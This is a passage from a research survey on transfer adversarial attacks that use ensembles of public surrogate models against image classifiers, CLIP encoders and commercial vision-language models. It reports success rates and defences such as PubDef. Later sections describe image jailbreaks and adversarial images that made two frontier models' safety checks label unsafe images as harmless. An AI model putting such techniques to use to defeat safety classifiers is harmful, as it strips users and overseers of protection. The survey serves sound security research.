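Most of the attacks so far fix their surrogates in advance or, like SEA, draw them at random at each step. An attacker with dozens of public models could instead rely on the most useful ones, and a few good surrogates might then replace a large ensemble. Yang and colleagues tried to learn which models to pick but did no better than chance. Two other methods, X-Transfer and BASES, reportedly achieve large gains by choosing or weighting surrogates.

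### Picking the encoders that are hardest to fool

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind T-SEA) attacked CLIP encoders with a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. The pattern has to work on unseen images as well as unseen models, which is harder than altering one image at a time, but the attacker computes it only once.

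A CLIP encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that should lie close to the embedding of a matching caption. X-Transfer perturbs the image to move its embedding away from the original one. The loss for each encoder is the similarity between the two embeddings, so a low loss means the perturbation has succeeded against that encoder. Encoders of any design can join the pool, because the attack uses only their embeddings and gradients.

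Each step of the attack runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of photographs and add the current perturbation to all of them.
2. Score every encoder in the pool and select the k encoders with the highest scores.
3. Compute the loss of each selected encoder and update a running average of its losses, R.
4. Average the k losses and move each colour value of the perturbation one small step in the direction that lowers the average.
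5. Clip any value that exceeds the perturbation budget, ε = 12/255.

The score in step 2 comes from research on bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that still need testing. The score of encoder i is

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the attack has picked that encoder and n is the total number of picks. The "payout" is the loss, so the rule favours encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled. The second term favours encoders that the attack has neglected.

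Suppose the attack has made 1,000 picks. Encoder A has an average loss of 0.6 after 100 picks, which gives it a score of 0.97. Encoders B and C both have an average loss of 0.3, but the attack has picked B 40 times and C only 20 times, so their scores are 0.89 and 1.13. The rule picks C first, because its low average loss is based on only 20 picks, and then A, because it is hard to fool.

Over a whole run, this effectively weights the surrogates by difficulty. Vision transformers were picked most often from the largest pool, and the ten most frequent picks included very large ones trained on very large collections of captioned images.

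### Success by pool size

Huang and colleagues tested pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders against nine encoders outside the pools and four vision-language models. They scored untargeted attacks by the share of normal performance the target lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% scores 75%. They scored targeted attacks on the encoders by how often the target matched the image to the attacker's chosen text. The first two columns of results are averages over eight classification datasets, and the last two are averages over the four vision-language models on one captioning dataset and one question-answering dataset.

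| Pool | Picked per step | Encoders, untargeted | Encoders, targeted | Captions, untargeted | Questions, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | not reported | 18.7% | 16.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 32.2% | 25.6% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 79.7% | 37.2% | 32.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 80.4% | 43.9% | 32.8% |

Against the encoders, the gains from a larger pool shrank while success rates were still well below 100%. The log-odds of untargeted success rose by about 0.22 per doubling up to a pool of 32, then by 0.11 in the last doubling. Targeted success flattened even more clearly. With the three pools, it was 50.1%, 56.0% and 57.2% on ImageNet, and 44.2%, 54.4% and 54.5% on a dataset of car models. The 100% limit can't explain why these rates level off below 60%, so these results are better evidence of saturation than Yang and colleagues' results.

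The flattening can't be due to unused models either, though it could be with SEA. X-Transfer makes one pass through the ImageNet training photographs in batches of 1,024, which takes about 1,250 steps. It therefore picks each encoder about 310 times on average at all three pool sizes.

Redundancy among the encoders probably explains part of this result. The pools of 32 and 64 each contain three pairs of encoders saved one epoch apart in the same training run. A universal perturbation may also stop improving with fewer surrogates than a perturbation made for one image, because a single pattern has to mislead models about every image. The result is therefore hard to apply to the attacks of Liu and colleagues, who altered each image separately.

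Success on captioning keeps rising as the pool grows, and the last doubling, to 64 encoders, added more than the one before. Two of the four vision-language models, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, use a very large encoder from the EVA-CLIP family, and the pool of 64 adds a closely related one. That could explain why the attack's success on BLIP2's captions rose by 11 points. It doesn't explain the 6-point rise on OpenFlamingo, which uses an encoder from OpenAI, or why the same perturbations did no better on questions. Whether the gains stop by 64 encoders evidently depends on the task as well as the models.

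The paper reports a steeper rise for adversarial patches, which replace part of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. Success rose from 49.9% with 16 encoders to 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. However, Huang and colleagues also relaxed the penalty on patch size each time they enlarged the pool, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the extra encoders.

### How much the selection rule adds

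In a pool of 16 encoders, the bandit rule achieved 69.2%, and random selection achieved 66.9%. A simpler rule based on the same reward, which alternates between exploring and picking the hardest encoders, achieved 69.0%. Huang and colleagues' baseline of one encoder achieved 48.4%, so random selection from the pool accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained with the bandit rule. This suggests that the reward is not the main reason for the attack's success, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it is. On the log-odds scale, the reward adds about as much as half a doubling of the pool, or six or seven extra encoders.

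The number of encoders picked per step mattered even less. Picking one did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of graphics-card time instead of 8.0. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, much of the benefit of a full ensemble came from averaging more gradients in each step. The difference is probably due to the length of the run. Their attack took ten steps, so each had to point in roughly the right direction. X-Transfer takes about 1,250 steps, and each moves a colour value by at most half a level out of the 12 allowed, so the quirks of different encoders tend to cancel out across steps.

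The loss function mattered far more than the selection rule. ETU, an earlier attack with a loss designed for CLIP, had a 49.8% success rate with a single encoder. When Huang and colleagues combined ETU's loss with their own selection from a pool of 16 encoders, the success rate was no higher, at 48.2%.

### Tuning the weights with queries

X-Transfer chooses surrogates without any information about the target. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, instead used a few queries to find out which surrogates to emphasise. Their method, BASES, replaces the plain average of the losses with a weighted sum,

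w₁L(f₁(x), y) + … + w_N L(f_N(x), y),

in which the weights add up to 1. It works in two loops. The inner loop crafts an image for a given set of weights, and the outer loop adjusts the weights.

1. Start with equal weights, craft an image and submit it. This first query is an ordinary transfer attack.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and craft two new images, one with slightly more weight on that surrogate and one with slightly less.
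3. Submit both, and keep the weights of the image that came closer to fooling the target.
4. Repeat with the next surrogate, and stop as soon as an image succeeds.

The outer loop can change only the weights, so the number of surrogates, N, sets the size of the search. With 20 surrogates, it searches over 20 weights (strictly 19 free ones, because they add up to 1), compared with about 150,000 colour values in the image. The earlier attacks in the paper's comparison searched between 1,000 and 7,500 dimensions. Adjusting every weight once takes 2N queries, which is 8 for four surrogates and 40 for 20. A larger ensemble offers a wider range of images but takes more queries to tune.

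In the experiments, the wider range mattered more. Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three classifiers with 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, using 100 photographs and ε = 16/255. Success rose with the number of surrogates. With 20, the first query fooled VGG-19 54% of the time, and success reached 96% within 50 queries. On DenseNet-121, the attack reached 98% with 10 surrogates and 100% with 20. In a larger test with 1,000 photographs and 20 surrogates, it succeeded 95.9% of the time on VGG-19, with an average of 3.0 queries, and over 99% of the time on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, with an average of 1.8.

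These success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that send no queries, because BASES can make up to 50 attempts on each photograph. The computation grows with the number of surrogates. Crafting one image took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates and 18 seconds with 20.

The increase in attack success with N may be due in large part to which models were added. Cai and colleagues enlarged the ensemble by going down a fixed list. The first four surrogates include no DenseNet or ResNeXt, but the next six include one of each, and two of the three targets belong to those families. At N = 20, the ensemble contains two VGGs, two DenseNets and a ResNeXt, so every target has at least one closely related surrogate.

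### Why the queries helped

It is also doubtful that the rise in success from 54% to 96% came from adjusting the weights. With 20 surrogates, each adjustment changes a weight by a tenth of its starting value, and 50 queries allow only 24 adjustments, barely more than one per surrogate, so the final weights must be close to equal. Cai and colleagues also varied the size of the adjustment twentyfold and found that it hardly affected the results.

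Another of their experiments casts further doubt on how much the weights matter. They tuned the weights against VGG-19, saved the series of images this produced, and submitted the images in order to six other classifiers that return only a label. The attack fooled five of them almost every time, even though the weights were tuned for VGG-19. The exception was ViT-L/16, a transformer related to only one of the 20 surrogates. Success on it rose from 18% at the first image to 63% by the end.

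A simpler explanation is that the attacker gets many attempts with slightly different images. If each attempt independently had a 54% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 96% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph are far from independent, so the attacker needs more of them to reach that rate. The pseudocode also appears to start each new image from the previous perturbation, so later images would benefit from more iterations of the ordinary attack, however the surrogates are weighted.

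### TransferBench and favourable surrogates

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack more strictly. They argue that earlier researchers chose surrogates that suited the target, tested few robust targets, and didn't check whether the attack needed its queries. Of the eight earlier methods the team lists in its conference slides, six used only three or four surrogates, and BASES used the most.

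The benchmark covers three groups of settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 17 in total. The surrogates resemble the target in the homogeneous settings and come from different architecture families in the heterogeneous ones. In the robust settings, the targets have defences against adversarial examples. The project page lists 15 attacks and 11 target models. Every attack has the same query limit, and the comparison includes baselines that never use the target's outputs to improve the image, such as the plain average.

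Similarity between the surrogates and the target mattered most. Success was high in the homogeneous settings and fell sharply when the surrogates came from different model families than the target. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) also reports a significant drop in success when an attack built only on convolutional networks is used against a vision transformer. In all three groups of settings, the existing query-guided methods did worse than the baselines in TransferBench. Brau and colleagues describe attacks on robust models as an open problem.

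They report that using queries to refine the attack brings "little to no benefit". In a poster, the team also reports that refinement never beat the plain average. Submitting successive images only to check whether one succeeds, without changing any weights, worked better than refinement. This agrees with the simpler explanation of BASES, that queries help by giving the attacker more attempts. The result applies to attacks allowed only a small number of queries, so it doesn't conflict with the high success of attacks that send thousands.

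A few queries to the target may be more useful for choosing a surrogate than for weighting a fixed set. In *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, Maho (2023) found that a transfer attack from a badly chosen surrogate can do worse than an attack that uses no surrogate. The paper proposes a measure called FiT, which ranks candidate surrogates after a few queries to the target. Switching surrogates changes the attack much more than moving a weight from 5% to 5.5%, so TransferBench's negative result on weight refinement doesn't settle whether using queries to choose surrogates works.

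### Adversarially trained surrogates

Attackers would like to know which kind of surrogate generally transfers best, but two studies from late 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about adversarially trained models.

*Defense That Attacks* recommends adversarially trained models as surrogates. It compares four of its 36 adversarially trained architectures with ordinary versions of the same designs. The targets were eight larger architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 public models, some defended and some not, and found that whether a defended surrogate is the better choice depends on the target. The table shows how often the ImageNet targets misclassified the altered images. The figures from Fenaux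 and colleagues are averages over all nine attacks, and the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Study | Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ε = 16/255 | ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| *Defense That Attacks*, ε = 16/255 | adversarially trained | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4/255 | ordinary | 57.4% | 30.0% |
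| Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4/255 | defended | 32.4% | 32.6% |

These rates include mistakes that the targets make on unaltered images. In the second study, ordinary targets got 24.2% of unaltered images wrong and defended targets got 28.3% wrong, so the attacks added only 1.7 percentage points on defended targets with ordinary surrogates and 4.2 with a defended one. The stronger attacks gained more from switching to a defended surrogate. One of them, VNI-FGSM, went from adding 1.7 points to adding 8.1.

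Both studies find that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to the features the models use. In its maps of the pixels that influenced the classification of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. A perturbation that works on one adversarially trained model therefore has to attack features that the others also use.

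The two studies found different results for ordinary targets. Robust surrogates helped slightly in the first and did much worse in the second, most likely because of the perturbation budget. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained to resist changes of only 2 levels, while the attack could make changes of 16. With a budget that large, the attack can defeat the surrogate's defences and alter large, widely shared features. Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4 levels on ImageNet, the same budget that the RobustBench ranking uses to test these models' defences. At that budget, the attack often fails on the robust surrogate itself, so it has little to transfer.

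The results for LGV, which continues training a surrogate before attacking it, support this explanation. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness. With their most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV made ordinary targets misclassify 95.5% of images, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%. *RobustBlack* also finds that robust surrogates do better than ordinary ones against robust targets but worse against an ordinary ResNet-50.

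Fenaux and colleagues found that a surrogate's robustness didn't predict how well its attacks transferred, but they tested only defended models, so the result doesn't show whether defended models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a white-box attack, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten as a surrogate against the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. This isn't strong evidence that the two are unrelated among defended models, because with only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance.

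Adversarial training therefore makes a model a better surrogate for some targets, but more of it doesn't reliably help. Neither study tested ensembles that mix adversarially trained and ordinary models. The best evidence on mixing is Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which CWA benefited greatly from two adversarially trained surrogates. A large pool of ordinary models doesn't make up for a lack of adversarially trained ones. When the perturbation stayed within the pixel limit, X-Transfer's attack, built with ordinary CLIP encoders, reduced the accuracy of two adversarially trained encoders by only 13.4% and 6.6%.

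### How far choice can replace number

A single well-matched surrogate can work better than several poorly matched ones, as Yang and colleagues' tests on DeiT-B showed, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the target. An attacker without that knowledge can use a larger pool to improve the odds of including a good match. Suppose one public model in ten would transfer well to a particular hidden target, and the attacker draws surrogates at random. The chance of including at least one of these is 34% with four surrogates, 88% with 20 and 99.9% with 64. Drawing more surrogates helps a lot up to about 20 and hardly at all beyond 40. This effect could explain some of the flattening in the measured curves, even if the surrogates' noise had not finished averaging out.

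Including the right model isn't enough if the others in the ensemble outweigh it, as may have happened to the two adversarially trained classifiers in Liu and colleagues' pool. X-Transfer's rule partly counteracts this by returning to encoders that the perturbation hasn't fooled, but the encoder hardest to fool isn't necessarily the one most like the target.

If the target is unknown, the best substitute for a very large ensemble is probably a smaller one that covers different kinds of model, such as convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained versions of both. Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes less computation: making varied versions of a few base networks. This can reduce noise, but if all the base networks are convolutional, the variants will probably share their weaknesses against transformers.

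## Tests on closed commercial systems

Attackers usually have to choose surrogates for a commercial vision-language model without knowing its model family, because outsiders can't see which image encoder it uses or how it preprocesses images. Liu and colleagues attacked such systems with up to 12 surrogates. Most later attacks have used one to six, and the best of them often succeed against much newer systems.

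### Twelve CLIP encoders

The six commercial targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Tencent's Hunyuan and Alibaba's Qwen-VL Plus. CLIP encoders don't output labels, so the attack moves the altered photograph's embedding towards the embedding of a picture of the intended object, such as a cat. Liu and colleagues otherwise kept the set-up of their attack on classifiers, including the five labels and the combination of CWA and SSA.

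At a budget of ε = 8/255, success rose with the number of surrogates roughly in line with the log-linear fit and passed 30% for most labels. This is by the stricter of the two measures, which excludes descriptions that mention noise. These rates are too far below 100% for that limit to bend the curve, so this would be a good place to look for saturation. However, going from one surrogate to 12 is only about 3.6 doublings, and many curves look straight over that range. The results show that a dozen encoders work better than one or two against commercial systems, but they can't show whether adding a thirtieth would help.

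The paper's highest success rates come from easier conditions, with twice the budget and the looser measure, which only requires the description to mention the object. The table shows success under this measure, and its averages cover all five labels.

| Target | Average, ε = 8/255 | Average, ε = 16/255 | "Cat", ε = 16/255 | "Car", ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 99% | 52% |
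| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 92% | 50% |
| Hunyuan | 47% | 84% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 98% | 54% |

An earlier version of the abstract reported success rates above 90% on proprietary models such as GPT-4o. The latest version reports more than 80% and emphasizes Claude's resilience. The lower figure is the better summary because the average success rate across the six models is 82%, and the rate against GPT-4o exceeds 90% for only three of the five labels. The average success rate was lowest against Claude at the larger budget, but lowest against Gemini at the smaller one.

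The choice of label strongly affected success. "Car" was the hardest label by at least 28 points on all six models and on three open models that the team also tested. A lack of training examples can't explain this, though Liu and colleagues suggest it as the reason labels such as "deer" are harder in their attacks from classifiers. "Deer" succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o, and cars are surely common in training data. Cars also weren't unusually hard in the tests on classifiers. The cause may be the particular car pictures that the attack tried to match, or a judge that didn't count words such as "vehicle". A study that tested only one label would have reported near-perfect success with "cat" but only about 50% with "car".

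### More classifiers against chat models

Yang and colleagues tested SEA on two commercial chat models, Qwen and ChatGLM, with their pool of 20 convolutional classifiers. On 100 photographs, they compared using the same four surrogates throughout with drawing a new four from the pool at each step. Drawing from the pool raised the success rate of untargeted attacks from 40% to 52% on Qwen and from 39% to 50% on ChatGLM. It also did better than the fixed four on Google's and Baidu's image-recognition services.

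With 100 photographs, a 12-point difference is less than two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. But both attacks used the same photographs, which makes the comparison more reliable, and the improvement appeared on all four systems, so it is probably real. The change raised the log-odds of success by only about 0.5 on the chat models, compared with 1.1 on ordinary and defended classifiers. Adding convolutional classifiers probably helps less against systems that learned from captions.

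The measure of success was also loose. The researchers asked each chat model for a one-word label and counted any change from its label for the original photograph. A change from "dog" to "puppy" would count, so some of the 40% may not be real errors. These changes would make the benefit of extra surrogates look smaller than it is, because they occur at any N.

### Three or four encoders with a better attack

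*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its method, M-Attack, uses only three CLIP encoders. At each step, it randomly crops the altered image and the target image, then moves the embedding of the first crop towards that of the second. Cropping and ensembling together improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains. Similarly, the benefit of extra surrogates in CWA depended on how the attack combined them. UnivIntruder, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, uses a single CLIP model.

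In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in M-Attack. Its gradients from successive steps were almost at right angles to each other, even when the two crops shared most of their pixels. A vision transformer's grid of patches is fixed, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and, with them, the gradient's direction. Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. It also adds a few pictures similar to the target picture as further targets, and uses four encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes.

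Averaging over crops works like averaging over surrogates. The paper's limit on the remaining noise is the same formula from which the effective number of surrogates is derived, with crops in place of models. Ten crops with a correlation of 0.1 would count as about five independent ones. Averaging over crops can't remove an encoder's quirk if it appears in every crop, so crops can only partly replace extra surrogates.

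The next table compares attacks on three recent commercial models. Each attack has a perturbation budget of 16/255 and uses 100 pairs of source and target images.

| Attack | N | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 44% | 45% | 87% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 48% | 38% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 6 | 73% | 75% | 99% |

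MPCAttack uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (an image encoder trained without captions) and a small vision-language model. M-Attack-V2 clearly beat it on both GPT models with only four encoders. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and the vision-language model to M-Attack-V2, bringing its total to six surrogates, success rose by 13 and 14 points on the GPT models. The larger ensemble helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more surrogates and how much from having three kinds.

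Zhao and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that combines CWA and SSA, like the 12-encoder attack, but uses a different ensemble. It succeeded 11% to 17% of the time on the three models. They didn't test the 12-encoder attack itself, so it is unclear how much of its success on GPT-4o would carry over to current systems.

An attack with few surrogates can still need a lot of computation. With ten crops, four encoders and 300 steps, M-Attack-V2 computes about 12,000 gradients for each image. The 12-encoder attack takes 40 steps, so it would compute about 9,600 if SSA makes 20 altered copies at each step, as it did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The newer attack processes more views of the image instead of using more models. Extra views also help less as their number grows. Going from 5 crops to 40 raised success from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol,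 or about three points per doubling.

### Success with one to four surrogates

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how N affects success on commercial systems. Its method, O-Attack, changes the attack in three main ways. It matches embeddings from several late layers of each encoder, whereas earlier attacks use only the last. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders at each step, which imitates having more surrogates. It also penalises differences in success between surrogates, to discourage perturbations that fool only some of them.

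The table shows average success on six commercial models: Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, GPT 5.4, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5.

| Attack | N | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 6 | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| O-Attack | 2 | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |

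(The paper counts six surrogates for MPCAttack but names only five.)

With the same three encoders, O-Attack succeeded about twice as often as M-Attack, and it beat three-encoder M-Attack even when using only one. For attackers with few surrogates, improving the algorithm has helped more than adding models.

In O-Attack, the second surrogate added 12.6 points on average, the third 8.8 and the fourth 0.8. A log-linear curve through the results for one and three surrogates rises 13.5 points per doubling and predicts 87% for four, so the measured 82.2% looks like early saturation. But the fourth encoder has the same architecture as one of the first three and differs from it only in training data, and the attack's other settings may suit three encoders better than four. A different kind of surrogate might have added more, as it apparently did for M-Attack-V2.

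The small gain from adding a fourth surrogate is also uncertain because the sample appears to be small. The four-surrogate results for individual models are all whole percentages, which suggests they come from 100 images, whereas the main three-surrogate results use 1,000. With 100 images, the standard error of each model's success rate is about four points, so the 4.8-point rise on GPT 5.4 and the 2.9-point fall on Gemini 3.1 could both be noise.

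Imitated surrogates helped more here than in the earlier tests of Ghost Networks. Without the random switching, O-Attack's success fell from 81.4% to 71.2%, about as much as it would fall from losing one of its three encoders. Using ten crops instead of three raised success from 71.7% to 81.4% but increased the time per image from 86 to 245 seconds. Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 had an even larger effect, reducing success by 34 points to 47.7%, whereas going from one encoder to four raised it by 22 points.

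### The choice of encoders

Zhao and colleagues compared four pairs of encoders before settling on their ensemble of four. On Claude 3.7, the pairs succeeded 5%, 6%, 16% and 70% of the time. The pair that reached 70% was the least successful of the four on GPT-4o (79%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59%). The other three reached 91% to 96% on GPT-4o and 81% to 92% on Gemini.

They then tested six ensembles of four encoders, all of which included the pair that had worked on Claude. These succeeded 59% to 73% of the time on Claude 3.7, so the two extra encoders helped little or not at all there. On GPT-4o and Gemini, however, all six succeeded at least 90% of the time. An attacker who knew which pair suits each target would have needed only two encoders, so the larger ensembles mainly removed the need for that knowledge.

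That knowledge came from testing on the commercial systems themselves. Each image is still a pure transfer attack, since nobody adjusts it after seeing the target's output, but the ensemble was chosen using the outputs of three earlier targets. The results on GPT-6 and other later models are a fairer test, because they were not used to choose the ensemble.

### Newer models and changing services

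Zhao and colleagues tested the most recent commercial models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol). M-Attack-V2 succeeded at least 90% of the time on Grok and Gemini across a wide range of settings. Extra surrogates can't raise those success rates much, so only the GPT-6 models leave much room to measure the effect of N.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* tested O-Attack on ten slightly older frontier models, where its success rate averaged 77.1%, and on 14 other widely used models. Success rates ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6. The paper also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. More reasoning didn't reliably protect them. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a lot of it, a difference that could be due to chance.

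A model family's resilience can change quickly. In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that M-Attack-V2 raised success from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0 and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5. In the paper's later revision, the order is reversed, with the attack succeeding 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 60% on GPT-6 Astra. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also reports a higher success rate for M-Attack-V2 on Claude 4.6 (76.4%) than on GPT 5.4 (46.5%). The companies may have changed their encoders, image processing or training, but an outsider can't tell which. A curve of success against N on one version of a service therefore doesn't reliably predict the results on the next version.

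The same attack can also give different results on the same model. In the revised paper, M-Attack-V2 with four encoders and apparently unchanged settings succeeded 60%, 68% and 69% of the time on GPT-6 Astra in three experiments. On GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded 58%, 72% and 76% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used the services' default sampling, which lets a model answer the same question differently each time, and this may explain part of the variation. The apparent gain from using six surrogates instead of four on GPT-6 Astra is therefore 13 points when measured against the 60% result, but four points against the 69% result.

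### What the judges count as success

The same set of altered images can produce very different success rates depending on how success is defined. In the recent tests, the attacked model describes the altered image, and a second language model scores how closely the description matches the target picture, from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues count a score of 0.3 as a success, whereas *One Attack to Fool Them All* requires more than 0.5. The 12-encoder attack needed only a mention of one object, which is easier than matching a whole scene. Its 82% average is therefore not comparable with O-Attack's 81.4%, although both attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

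Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. With four encoders, 69% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 50% matched at least half, and 20% matched all of them. The attack's success rate according to the judge was 60%. Some matches happen by chance, since an older attack that the judge almost never rated a success still matched a quarter of the keywords 14% of the time. Comparing ensemble sizes is safest within one paper, with the same judge, threshold and targets.

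Outsiders also don't know whether a service compresses, resizes or filters images before its model sees them. Such processing could destroy part of a perturbation and make a vulnerable encoder look resilient. In the closest laboratory evidence, Liu and colleagues tested classifiers behind either JPEG compression or a reduction in colour levels, and attack success still rose with N in both cases. This suggests that simple processing doesn't remove the benefit of extra surrogates, but a commercial service may combine several steps or change them without notice.

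Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested attacks directly on cloud image services and found them less effective than published papers had suggested. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes in earlier evaluations. The high success rates they question come from attacks that send up to 1,000 queries, so the finding doesn't apply directly to transfer attacks. It is still a good reason to prefer tests on the real services over tests on local copies of a model.

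### When larger ensembles fail to transfer

The attacks so far change how the target interprets an image. An image jailbreak instead makes the model obey a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *One Attack to Fool Them All* cites *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025), which found that image jailbreaks generally did not transfer to other vision-language models, even when they were crafted on an ensemble.

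Changing what a model sees in an image probably relies more on features that models share than a jailbreak does. To make a dog look like a cat, the attacker only has to change visual features that many encoders share. The language part of the target then works normally and describes a cat. A jailbreak has to control how the language part responds, which depends on how each company connected it to the encoder and trained it to refuse requests. If the surrogates and the target have little of this in common, averaging over more surrogates removes noise but leaves almost no common signal.

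Adversarial images can defeat a model's safety check without a jailbreak. *One Attack to Fool Them All* tested O-Attack with three public encoders as surrogates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to classify images from four categories of unsafe content as safe or unsafe. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Both models still classified the images as instructed, but they described the unsafe scenes as harmless.

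## What public models mean for attackers and defenders

Most of the attacks described so far, including the successful ones on commercial systems, relied on surrogates that anyone can download. The size of an attacker's ensemble therefore depends mainly on what others have published and how much computing power the attacker has. Defenders can download the same models to prepare for attacks.

### The attacker's costs

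A pretrained model saves the attacker from collecting labelled images and training a surrogate, and a transfer attack needs no queries that the provider could count or block. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can use every public model built for the target's task, but can't train a new one or send the target many queries. This applies to uses such as authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt may expose the attacker. The project page, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, predicts that such attacks will be the most common kind because they need the fewest resources. A company can stop white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret, and it can limit queries, but neither measure affects an image that the attacker made entirely on other models.

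An attack still takes time and memory, and how much depends on which models the attacker picks as well as how many. Yang and colleagues needed 1.8 minutes and 7.3 gigabytes of graphics memory to craft 1,000 images on four ResNets. Four dual-path networks took 6.4 minutes and 21.9 gigabytes, yet the two ensembles fooled the targets almost equally often. Drawing four models per step from the pool of 20 took about 14 gigabytes. Using all 20 in every step would take about five times as much, although an attacker could save memory by running the models one after another, which takes longer.

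The attacker also needs to know roughly what the target does. A dog-breed classifier is little use as a surrogate for a system that classifies X-rays, and a specialised task may have no public models. Li, Ma and colleagues note in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (2025) that transfer attacks often fail when the surrogate and the target differ in architecture or training.

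### Training against public models

If attackers use public models, a defender can craft the same attacks first and train on them. PubDef, the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues propose, does this in four steps.

1. Sort the public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training (one limits the change to each pixel, the other the total change), and training to withstand corruption such as noise or blur.
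2. Pick one model from each group.
3. Craft adversarial versions of the training images on each of these source models.
4. Train a new model on the original and adversarial images together, typically picking one source at random at each training step.

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the model being trained, so it needs new examples as that model changes. PubDef uses fixed source models, so the defender can craft all the examples in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PubDef takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training for 50 passes through the data.

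The test paired each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 combinations. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the most damaging combination.

| Dataset | No defence | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
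| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 17.4. PubDef is also far more accurate under attack. Its drop in ordinary accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100, at 5.3 points.

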